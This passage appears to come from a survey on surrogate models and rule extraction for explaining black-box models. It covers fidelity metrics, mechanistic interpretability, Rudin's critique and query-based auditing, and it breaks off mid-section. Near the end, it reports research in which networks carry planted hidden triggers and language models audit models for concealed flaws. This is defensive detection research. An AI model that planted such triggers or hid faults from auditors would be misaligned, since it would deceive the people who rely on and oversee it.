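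Sabbatini and Calegari want the score to remove human bias from comparisons, but here the method that scores best depends on the choice of weights, and they acknowledge having no objective way to set them. They measure size only by the number of rules or leaves because, they write, no established technique can measure the complexity of a single rule. A rule that outputs a constant therefore counts the same as one that outputs a formula with twenty coefficients.

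Completeness can be ambiguous too. It can mean the share of the input space that the rules cover, which is the definition used in the experiments, or the share of test inputs that get an answer. On the energy data, GridEx's 13 rules covered 9.7% of the space but answered every test input. Its R² was 0.98, which gives an ICE of 0.07 by the first definition and 0.74 by the second.

The single number also leaves out the largest error, the query distribution and any instability between runs. In the example of two sensors that always agree, the surrogate that attributes the output to the wrong sensor has an ICE of 0.981, the same as the exact formulas with uniform queries. A score like this can help a program narrow hundreds of candidates down to a few, but the person choosing among those few needs the separate figures.

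### The same learner without the black box

Rules extracted from a black box may predict the true values well because the data contain an easy pattern that the same rule learner would have found without the black box. One can check this by fitting the learner to the true targets and comparing the two sets of rules on both accuracy and fidelity. If the rules learned from the true targets match the black box's outputs as closely as the extracted rules do, the extraction has revealed little about that particular model.

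In the example model, if the real quantity also jumps at x2 = 0.5, the rules extracted from the black box and the rules learned from the true targets will be the same. If the real quantity is just 4·x1 and the black box learned the jump by mistake, the extracted rules have a fidelity R² of 1 and the rules from the true targets have −0.74, so querying the black box raised fidelity by 1.74.

Sabbatini and Calegari ran half of this check on GridREx in 2022, using the six StairwAI data sets. The first two columns of scores give the MAE against the true values, for rules fitted to the black box's outputs and for rules fitted to the true targets. The third gives the MAE against the black box for the rules fitted to its outputs. They didn't report this for the rules fitted to the true targets, but the published errors give a range for it. If those rules have an MAE of 1.5 against the true values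 and the black box has one of 0.4, the MAE between the rules and the black box must be between 1.1 and 1.9.

| Data set | With the black box, against truth | Without it, against truth | With the black box, against black box | Without it, against black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 to 8.9 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 3.1 to 19.7 |
| 4 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 20.3 to 23.3 |
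| 5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 to 7.7 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 to 2.7 |

GridREx did about as well without the black box, learning from the true targets instead. Each approach had the lower error against the true targets on three data sets. Both produced the same number of rules except on data set 4, where learning from the true targets gave five rules instead of four. Sabbatini and Calegari conclude that when data are plentiful, it is better to skip the black box and save the work of training it.

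The black box therefore added almost nothing to prediction here. This is because GridREx draws random queries only in boxes with too few records. Each data set has about 9,700 training records and the surrogates have three to five rules, so most boxes probably needed no extra queries. The black box only replaced the true targets with smoother ones, and a linear fit already averages out the noise when there are thousands of records per rule. Sabbatini and Calegari expect queries to help when data are sparse, which fits the earlier PRELIM results with 100 and 400 records.

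The two sets of rules are harder to compare as explanations. On data set 6 the extracted rules were clearly closer to the black box, at 0.7 against at least 1.1. On data sets 1 and 4 the difference can't be large, and on the other three the ranges are too wide to tell which set is closer. Comparing the second set's predictions with the black box's outputs on the test inputs would have shown this directly.

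### Faithful surrogates that predict badly

A surrogate can also clearly fail this check. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) used one linear formula for the whole input space as the surrogate. On a data set of medical insurance costs, the formula fitted to a neural network's outputs had a fidelity R² of 0.92. The scores against the true costs were as follows.

| Model | R² against true costs |
|---|---|
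| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Anyone who wants a simple way to predict costs should therefore fit the formula to the data. Eshbaugh argues that the network outperforms a linear model because of the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses. That part makes up only 8% of the variance in the network's outputs, but it can still affect accuracy a great deal.

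This explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than the other linear formula. If both formulas are least-squares fits to the same records, they can differ only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear pattern. The network left 13% of the variance in costs unexplained. A drop in R² from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that a linear formula could explain 11 of those 13 percentage points, so adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² to 0.98. It is hard to believe that a properly trained network would miss so much linear structure. Part of the gap may come from fitting and scoring the models on different records, or from an unusual training run, which can't be ruled out because Eshbaugh gives only one figure per model. The size of the gap shouldn't be taken as typical.

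The other experiment tests what happens when inputs fall outside the training range. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and tested both models on that range and on the two ends. The results are root mean squared errors (RMSE) against the true prices.

| Test inputs | Fidelity R² | Network RMSE | Surrogate RMSE |
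|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

At the low end, fidelity collapsed although the network was still nearly as accurate as before. At the high end, fidelity was the same as in the middle, but the network's error had grown by almost 80% and the surrogate now predicted better than the network. Eshbaugh calls such surrogates highly faithful, which overstates an R² of 0.65. Still, the result shows that a steady fidelity score doesn't mean the black box is still accurate. To check that, users need true values for some of the new inputs.

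## What a surrogate shows about the model's reasoning

People often call a surrogate an explanation of the black box, and the word can mean several things. Take the two exact rules for the example model, which predict 4·x1 when x2 is at most 0.5 and 4·x1 + 6 when x2 exceeds 0.5. A reader might draw three different claims from them:

- a claim about outputs: when x1 is 0.3 and x2 is 0.6, the black box returns 7.2;
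- a claim about changes: if x2 rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and x1 stays the same, the output rises by 6;
- a claim about steps: the black box multiplies x1 by 4, compares x2 with 0.5, and adds 6 if x2 is larger.

Fresh queries from a stated distribution can support a claim about the model's outputs, within the limits worked out earlier. A claim about how the output changes with an input needs pairs of queries that differ only in that input. Such pairs are easier to get for a model than for a patient or a house, because anyone can rerun the model on the same record with one value altered. The claim must also state the starting point, because the effect can depend on it. Raising x2 from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, changes nothing.

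Claims about the steps a model takes need evidence from inside the model. A researcher has to find the part that carries an intermediate result, such as "x2 exceeds 0.5", force it to a different value, and check that the output changes by 6. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), it typically tries to recover the full algorithm a network has learned, in a simplified form people can understand. So far it has mostly done this for toy models trained on tasks such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

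### Right outputs, wrong changes

A surrogate can closely match a black box's outputs and still mispredict how they change when an input changes. One test is to draw a query, replace one input with a new random value, and compare the resulting changes in the black box's output and the surrogate's prediction. The table shows the results for the example model, with x1 and x2 independent and uniform. All figures are R².

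| Surrogate | Outputs | Changes from redrawing x1 | Changes from redrawing x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formulas | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predict 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Predict 2 or 8 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Split on x1, predict 1 or 9 | −0.77 | −6.00 | 0.00 |

The surrogate that predicts 2 or 8 has respectable fidelity, but it doesn't show what x1 does. The surrogate with four constants is better, though not for small changes in x1. Raising x1 by 0.1 always raises the black box's output by 0.4, while the surrogate's prediction stays the same in eight cases out of nine and rises by 2 in the other. The last row shows the surrogate that uses the wrong sensor. It scored 0.98 on readings from sensors that always agree.

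Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a proprietary model that the US justice system uses in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with those two variables. If the effect of age is curved, a linear fit leaves errors that vary with age, and the linear model can reduce some of them by giving weight to a variable correlated with age, such as race.

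Anyone able to run COMPAS could test whether changing an input changes the score by comparing pairs of queries that differ only in that input. If race isn't an input, changing a person's recorded race can't change the score, and a surrogate restricted to the model's inputs couldn't mention race. Restricting the surrogate this way is sensible, but it doesn't help when the model has two correlated inputs and uses only one of them.

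### The same test on language models

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far agreement on outputs goes together with agreement on changes. Their surrogates are not rule lists. They asked whether a language model whose internals are open can stand in for one that people can only query, and they separated three kinds of agreement:

- observational, meaning that the two models give similar predictions;
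- causal, meaning that their predictions shift in similar ways when the same piece of text disappears from the input;
- structural, meaning that their internals respond in similar ways.

They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks. The main task, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each of 3,270 questions they recorded the log-odds of the answer, which is positive when "true" is more probable under the model and negative when "false" is. They then deleted one sentence at a time, 27,516 in all, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between two models as the squared correlation of these numbers, which ranges from 0 to 1.

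The median pair agreed at 0.718 on predictions and 0.451 on the effects of deleting sentences. Chance agreement was 0.175, and repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.913 or better, so neither chance nor variation between runs accounts for the 0.451. Agreement on the effects fell to 0.168 when single words were deleted instead of sentences. Across all tasks, agreement was higher on predictions than on effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

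Part of this gap arises because two models that mostly answer correctly both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which alone produces a strong correlation. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", the scores were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for effects. For "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among the "true" questions that both models got right, the order reversed, with 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for effects. This comparison is somewhat unfair to predictions, because it keeps only cases where both models lean the same way.

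The example model has the same structure. A surrogate that predicts 2 in one half of the square and 8 in the other has an R² of 0.87 over the whole square, but an R² of 0 within either half, where its prediction is constant. A surrogate can therefore have a high overall R² because it captures a large difference between groups, even if it explains none of the variation within them.

The structural results suggest that inspecting a model's internals may not settle the matter. For the open models, attention patterns (how strongly a model weighs each part of the text) agreed at a median of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variance in the effects measured on another. The size of the internal shift after a deletion also agreed well (0.843), but its direction relative to the answer did not (0.201).

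An open model can still be a fair guide to a closed one in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported its answer, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for random guessing. It was right 47% of the time on the rest.

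These numbers don't carry over to rules fitted to a regressor. None of the open models had been fitted to the model it stood in for, and the squared correlation ignores scale, so a surrogate whose changes were all half the right size would still score 1. The closed models are also old, because the probabilities that the test needs aren't available for newer families such as GPT-5. But the procedure is easy to apply to a regressor, since it takes one extra query per test and the output needs no conversion to log-odds.

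### Same answers, different steps

More queries can improve the evidence for claims about outputs and changes. For claims about steps they can't, and the reason is an argument with three premises:

1. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps.
2. A query returns only an output, so both programs answer every query alike.
3. A pedagogical method uses nothing but queries, so with the same random draws it builds the same surrogate for both.

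It follows that the surrogate cannot show which of the two programs is running.

The example model could be written as either of two programs. Suppose the inputs come in hundredths, from 0.00 to 1.00. The first program multiplies x1 by 4 and adds 6 if x2 exceeds 0.5. The second looks up the number stored in the row for x1 and the column for x2 of a table with 101 rows and 101 columns, without multiplying, adding, or comparing anything with 0.5. For x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.6, both return 7.2.

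The two programs give the same output for all 10,201 possible queries, so this is not a sampling problem like the ones in earlier sections. GridREx would return the same two rules for both. As a description of the steps each program takes, those rules would be roughly right for the program that computes the sum and entirely wrong for the one that uses the table.

The premise that different programs can compute the same function is hard to dispute. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting, for which every computer science student learns several algorithms. Trained networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which small networks trained on modular addition learned qualitatively different algorithms.

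The premise that a query returns only an output is easier to challenge, because a computer also takes time to answer, and looking up a value in a table might take a different amount of time from computing a sum. Timing would be additional evidence, but none of the methods in this literature collects it. The remaining premise is just the definition of a pedagogical method.

Queries can't confirm a claim about the steps a black box takes, but they can refute many such claims, because the proposed steps have to produce the black box's outputs. For example, a single query at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 disproves the claim that the black box multiplies x1 by 5 and does nothing else when x2 is low, because it returns 4 instead of 5.

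### Is the simplest rule the real one?

A natural reply is that the table is far-fetched. If all 10,201 outputs fall on two straight ramps, the model surely computes the ramps, since the simplest program that fits the outputs is the most likely one.

The reply has some force, since a regular pattern does need a cause, but that cause may lie outside the model. If the table's entries came from training data that follow the formula, they would fall on the same two ramps. The simplicity would then come from whatever produced the data, and the model may have stored the result in a quite different way.

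Simplicity also depends on the surrogate's language, which the user chooses before the first query. If the rules can use formulas, the shortest exact surrogate has two rules. If they can use only constants, an exact surrogate for inputs in hundredths needs 202 rules, one for each value of x1 on each side of the jump. Each surrogate is the simplest exact one in its language, but the two suggest different steps in the model's reasoning.

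Two experiments on small networks whose computational steps are known show that this assumption can fail. Both examine transcoders, which are readable stand-ins for a layer of a network. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input. Its training penalises using many features at once, which pushes it to be simple in that sense.

Olah's model computes the absolute value of each input separately, and a transcoder normally recovered this computation. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responded to that point and reproduced it whole. The penalty favors using one feature instead of three, but the original model doesn't treat that point differently from any other. Olah describes the note as preliminary.

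The false feature does affect behaviour: near the repeated point, the transcoder's first output depends on all of the first three inputs, while the original's depends only on the first. When Olah added a penalty for such differences in the rates of change, the feature disappeared. For a regressor, one can estimate the same rates from paired queries. But this helps only where the surrogate behaves differently from the original, and the sum and the table have no such differences.

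*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a case closer to the lookup table. A network with hand-set weights checks, for four yes-or-no inputs, whether the first two differ and the last two differ. It first compares each pair, then combines the results. The transcoder trained on this network could pass information from an early layer directly to a later one. It reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but skipped the second step. It needed only eight features, four of which recognised the four input combinations for which the answer is yes.

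This transcoder had more information than a pedagogical method would, because its training data included the network's intermediate values. It still merged two steps into one, and the sparsity penalty encouraged this. The researchers found signs of the same tendency in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. The cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of an answer to features in the first two layers, while single-layer transcoders spread the attribution evenly across the layers. They call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the model's true steps.

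One commenter on this work cared about wrong steps only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplying, such as repeated addition and the one children learn at school, give the same answers on new inputs even though their steps differ. Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. New inputs are the right test of whether a surrogate predicts the model's behaviour, but even a perfect score on every input wouldn't show how the model works.

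Knowing about a model's internals can make a simple rule more credible. The network with ten tanh units has 41 parameters, so it can't be storing 10,201 unrelated numbers. But it could still make the jump in many ways, such as with one steep unit that contributes 6 or two that contribute 3 each. Inspecting the internals can also mislead. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier findings that similar pruning techniques can extract a well-performing part from a network with random weights, which raises the worry that pruning "finds" circuits that were never there.

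### Rudin's objection

Rudin has a more general objection to surrogates, which applies even if people only care about outputs. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a surrogate that always matched the black box could replace it, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%, so people can't trust it, and without a trustworthy explanation they can't trust the black box either.

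The figure of 90% suits classifiers. Constant rules for a regressor almost never match it exactly, so their error needs to be known and small enough for the purpose. The surrogate that predicts 1, 3, 7 or 9 is never off by more than 1, so it gives the right answer in every case when a decision depends on whether the output exceeds 5.

A low average error doesn't help an applicant whose own explanation is wrong. But someone with access to the black box can check each case by running the applicant's record through both the surrogate and the black box and comparing the results. As far as outputs go, this answers Rudin's worry that nobody can know whether a given explanation is correct.

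Matching the black box's output in one case isn't enough if the applicant also wants to know what to change. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the surrogate that predicts 2 or 8 agrees exactly with the black box, but an applicant who concluded from it that x1 makes no difference would be wrong. A few more queries to the black box around the applicant's record would show that x1 does make a difference.

Many decisions depend only on a model's outputs and how they change with the inputs. A regulator who asks whether a credit score falls when the postcode changes doesn't need to know whether the lender's model computes a sum or looks up a table, because the applicant gets the same score either way. The model's steps matter more to an engineer who wants to repair it, because changing one number in the table affects the output for one input, while changing the 6 in the sum affects the outputs for half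 of them.

The other half of Rudin's objection is that a perfect surrogate would make the model unnecessary. This is closer to advice than to criticism, since the owner probably should switch to the extracted rules if they are short and exact. But the black box's past decisions would still need explaining, and an outside auditor may have no power to replace the model.

Rudin prefers training a readable model from the start. She argues that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when the data has meaningful columns. Her main example is a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* agrees that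 readable models should come first where possible, but argues that complex models predict better in many situations and then need to be explained after training.

Most of the regressors in this literature use the kind of data Rudin has in mind, so her advice is worth trying before extracting rules. It won't always work. On one of the StairwAI data sets, the rules that GridREx learned directly from the true targets were far less accurate than the black box.

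Rudin also suggests renaming many so-called explanations. She considers them "summary statistics of predictions" and thinks calling them summaries or trends would mislead fewer people. The suggestion fits surrogates built from queries rather well, because they can summarise a model's outputs and, with paired queries, changes in those outputs.

### Exact copies of tree ensembles

The single tree of Vidal and Schiffer copies a forest exactly but can be far too large to read, which undermines the objection's assumption that a perfect copy would be readable.

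Another way to get an exact copy is to keep the forest's own trees but use fewer of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes such a method for classifiers, by Emine and colleagues. It goes as follows:

1. Find a small set of the original trees, with new weights, that gives the same classes as the full ensemble on a list of inputs.
2. Search for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original disagree.
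3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to the first step.
4. If there is none, stop. The two ensembles agree everywhere.

This method resembles a pedagogical one with well-chosen queries, but it also needs access to the cuts inside the trees. Without them, the search couldn't show that no disagreement exists anywhere, because an unknown function can do anything between queried points. One later version guarantees agreement only in the region where realistic data lie. Another also excludes inputs on which the original ensemble is unsure, which allows more pruning.

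An exact copy shows the full behaviour of the ensemble but not the steps the ensemble takes to produce its outputs. A forest of 500 trees puts an input through every tree and combines the results, whereas the equivalent single tree applies one sequence of tests. The pruned ensemble works more like the original because it reuses some of the same trees, though with different weights.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

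A surrogate that matches the model on familiar inputs may not match it on new ones unless it is an exact copy. In Eshbaugh's house-price test, for example, fidelity fell sharply for the lowest incomes. Friedman and colleagues studied the problem more systematically, using simplified versions of small language models.

The first task was matching brackets. Networks trained on 200,000 sequences of 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep, had to predict the right closing bracket. Test sequences had either a familiar pattern of opening and closing, a new pattern, or deeper nesting than any in training. The networks were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

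Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention step that finds the matching bracket in each network. In one version, they kept only the directions along which the step's internal values varied most. When they kept four of the 32 directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly every time on familiar patterns. Its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Someone studying the simplified network would therefore have underestimated the original's ability to handle them.

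A different simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention, made the opposite error. It matched the original network on both familiar and new patterns, but that didn't guarantee a match on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original and so would have hidden some of the original's failures.

The second task was predicting the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions, and the simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one part involved in this copying, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference this time, perhaps because real code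 contains other clues to the right bracket.

Their explanation is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to make it. A feature that hardly varies there gets lost, even if the model relies on it elsewhere. The example model shows how this works for a rule list. Suppose that in the familiar data x1 stays between 0.4 and 0.6, while x2 covers its full range. The surrogate that predicts 2 or 8 then looks excellent:

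| Inputs | Fidelity R² | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| x1 between 0.9 and 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |

The black box applies the same formula in both rows. Only the surrogate fails, because the slope along x1 contributed almost nothing to the variance when the rules were chosen.

These experiments used small networks and simplified one part at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger departures. The researchers also had full access to the networks' internals, so the failures don't come from relying on queries. A pedagogical method has an advantage here because it can query unfamiliar inputs before they occur, if someone thinks of them.

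### A surrogate as a scientific theory

If queries can't establish the steps in a model's reasoning, one response is to stop making claims about them. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) base their framework in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* on this response, borrowing from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's position in the philosophy of science. On this view, a good theory must fit everything people have observed, but accepting it doesn't require believing what it says about things nobody can observe.

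Applied to a black box, this means that a surrogate must reproduce the black box's output on every recorded observation. Whenever a new observation contradicts the surrogate, the people who maintain it must revise it until it fits again. They must also document how they built it and what each revision changed. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate captures the model's "true reasoning", so they do not need to assume that a simpler surrogate is closer to it. If two surrogates both fit, one may prefer the shorter because it is more useful, but this preference is not evidence that it is closer to the truth.

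Their demonstration uses an algorithm called CoBoT. The black box is a neural network that sorts abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. For each observation, CoBoT does the following:

1. Ask LIME, an existing explanation method, which inputs mattered most to this prediction, and keep at most three. LIME finds out by querying the black box on 5,000 altered copies of the observation.
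2. Look among the boxes that use exactly those inputs for one that contains the observation and carries the right class.
3. If no box contains it, stretch an existing box of the right class to include it, as long as this creates no conflict with earlier observations. Otherwise, start a new box.
4. If the observation lies in a box of the wrong class, dissolve that box and redistribute its contents.
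5. If two observations look identical on the chosen inputs but have different classes, allow one more input per box and rebuild everything.

After 4,177 observations, CoBoT had 20 boxes that fitted all of them, and only 187 observations (4.5%) had required a revision. CoBoT checks each observation before learning from it, so the revision rate is also a running test on fresh data. The test is harsh because it includes the early period, when there were hardly any boxes.

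The list of 20 boxes is short, but it can't make predictions on its own. The boxes belong to 16 different combinations of inputs, and finding the combination that applies to a new abalone requires running LIME, which needs the black box. The rules leave out this important part of the prediction. A tree or a GridEx list can at least make predictions without the black box.

For a regressor, the requirement to fit every observation would have to allow some error. Otherwise, the example model would need a separate box for nearly every value of x1 if each box output a constant. Allowing errors of up to 0.5 reduces the number to eight. If the boxes output formulas instead, two would be enough with or without the tolerance.

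As long as the two sensors agree, suitably detailed rules based on either one fit every reading, and the keepers may choose whichever is more convenient. If one sensor then fails, rules that put the jump on x1 can be wrong by about 6, and the keepers have to revise them. This revision is correct under the framework, but it comes only after the machine has acted on a reading that its operators misunderstood. On the first day, keepers with access to the black box could have queried a reading in which the sensors disagree.

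## Auditing a model through queries alone

Queries can't show how a model computes its outputs, but an auditor often needs to know only whether the model contains a fault that could harm someone. Organisations may come to use surrogates to find out. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), for example, recommends extracting a surrogate tree every week for audit files and reports to regulators. But even a tree with excellent fidelity may omit a fault, in which case its readers won't learn of it. People can also choose a surrogate that makes a model look better than it is, so auditors should build their own.

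### How high fidelity hides a fault

Suppose the example model has a fault that adds 10 to its output when both inputs exceed 0.968. With uniform, independent inputs, this affects 0.032², or 0.1%, of the square. The two rules that predict 4·x1 and 4·x1 + 6 leave the fault out. They are wrong by 10 on 0.1% of inputs, so their mean squared error is 0.001 · 10² = 0.1. The fault also raises the variance of the outputs slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5, which gives

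R² = 1 − 0.1/10.5 = 0.99.

The fault has lowered R² by only 0.01, and the MAE is just 0.01. But in one corner of the square, the model returns about 20 where the rules predict about 10.

A tree can miss this fault even with unlimited queries. With a limit of eight leaves, CART makes all its cuts on the jump and the ramp, because each of those cuts removes at least 0.06 units of variance, while no cut towards the fault removes more than 0.02. The finished tree has an R² of 0.98 but no leaf for the fault.

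Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, saw a tree fail in a similar way on a fault that was not rare. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients, using records that hid many deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients. As a result, the network underestimated the risk for this group. To find such groups, they fitted a formula that added up the separate effects of the inputs, then grew a regression tree on the remaining errors. The tree missed the group and picked out patients with an extreme laboratory value instead. The formula had probably already accounted for most of what sex, occupation or age could explain alone, so a first split on any of them gained little. An exhaustive search over combinations of conditions found the group, though with an age limit of 70 instead of 65.

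With more inputs, the queries themselves may miss the fault. If a fault occupies a tenth of the range of each of five inputs, it fills 0.1⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, of the space. The chance that 10,000 uniform queries all miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 = 0.90.

An auditor needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of hitting the rare pattern even once. Common patterns take far fewer. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to estimate accurately how much a text classifier's performance differed across groups.

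### Where to look

Faults are often easier to find than these figures suggest, because auditors can direct their queries at likely places.

An auditor can sweep a single input through its range while holding the others fixed. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) describe a good case for this in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. They trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy planning requests need a physicist's attention. A request that names a missing anatomical structure always needs it, but they taught three of the networks to let such requests through when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cc. Volumes ranged from 80 to 400 cc, and a fifth of randomly drawn requests had a missing structure, so only about one random request in 400 met both conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could test each network on up to 150 requests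 of its own design, and found the hidden trigger in one of the three.

An auditor can take an otherwise routine request with a missing structure and sweep the volume upward in steps of 3 cc. This takes 107 queries and can't miss a window 4 cc wide. An auditor who didn't suspect the missing-structure input could run the sweep twice, with that input on and then off. But sweeps work poorly for a fault that depends on many inputs at once. In the five-input example, a sweep passes through the fault only if each of the four fixed inputs is already in the right tenth of its range, which happens for one random starting point in 10,000.

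It is also worth testing extreme values. The faulty example model's input space has four corners, and a query at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 returns 20, which exposes the fault. Even with ten inputs, there are only 1,024 corners. However, odd behaviour at the edges may affect very few people. In the simulated study by Liu and Yang, several false alarms concerned patients with a very low laboratory value, where the network really did behave irregularly.

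Missing values need their own queries because many data sets store them as ordinary numbers. In the stroke data described below, a deficit that doctors could not assess has the same code as an absent one, and a separate input counts such deficits. An auditor has to change the deficit's code and the count together to see what the model predicts for a patient with a deficit that could not be assessed.

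Listing the surrogate's largest errors can also locate faults in the model, just as it located a misplaced cut earlier. Out of 10,000 uniform queries to the faulty example model, about ten land in the fault, and a few hundred more queries in that corner will show its borders. A surrogate that omits a fault can therefore still help find it, provided at least one query has hit it.

Finally, auditors need to know what the model should do. Nusrat and Nusrat could write the clinical protocol as code, so they compared each network with it on 399,528 requests. Networks with a hidden trigger each made 354 to 473 errors even outside the trigger's window, those with other planted flaws each made over 10,000, and healthy networks each made at most three. Checking all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. Few regressors have such an exact standard, but experts often know the direction of an effect. For instance,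 a model should not predict a lower risk of death because a stroke patient is unconscious.

### A blinded test on stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well such a search works when the auditor doesn't know whether a model is faulty. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, and trained models on the 11,749 who joined before April 1995. Some models predicted death within six months and others predicted death or dependency at six months, all from 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and neurological deficits. For each outcome, they trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which adds up separate effects and a few interactions), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

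The models returned log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. A drop of 1 in the log-odds turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Liu and Yang made three faulty copies of each of the eight models by adding one flaw to its output:

- **Underestimated group:** the log-odds fell by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being female and having lost part of the visual field. These groups held 6% to 13% of the training patients.
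- **Reversed risk factor:** a factor known to raise the risk lowered it by the same amount, or, for age, the whole effect ran backwards.
- **Implausible step:** the log-odds rose or fell by 1 above some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code and run the stroke model on any inputs it chose, but could not see the model's weights or files. The tool that ran the model added each flaw where Astra could not see it, and Liu and Yang checked afterwards that no code in these runs had tried to access what the tool hid. The instructions described the three kinds of problem but did not say that flaws had been planted. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times and had to return a list of problems and a formula that reproduced the model's output. A program judged the answers by rules fixed in advance.

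Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so we can count only 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. Astra missed one reversed factor, a disorder of spatial perception in the logistic regression for death. This was the smallest reversal, changing the log-odds by 0.58 for 18% of patients.

A flaw in one of the tree models reversed the effect of unconsciousness. It affected far fewer patients, changing the prediction for only 1% of those in the training data, yet Astra found it in every run. Random sampling from the data would rarely expose this flaw, but switching on the unconsciousness input for any patient reveals it.

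Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the flaws through queries, and it found all 24. It had an advantage over Astra because they knew which kinds of flaw to search for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. A short program may be enough when an auditor knows what sort of fault to expect.

### False alarms

Astra reported 1,132 problems, about ten per run on faulty models and 17 per run on clean ones. The program could check 1,089 of these against the models, and 60% failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into the last three columns of this table.

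| Reported problem | Checked | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described steps that existed but fell below the limit of 0.25 in the log-odds. Tree-based models are made of steps, so an auditor who lists them all will have a long list. Reports of a wrong direction were much less reliable. More than half of those checked described something the program could not find, and at least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals.

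The order of the list helped on faulty models, where Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. On clean models, however, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not in the model. A hospital that receives such a list doesn't know whether its model is faulty or clean, so it should check every reported problem with further queries, which don't require patient outcomes.

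### How faithful were the formulas?

Astra's formulas matched the stroke models more closely than a formula that an analyst fitted by a standard procedure. The scores below compare each formula with the models on patients from the later part of the trial.

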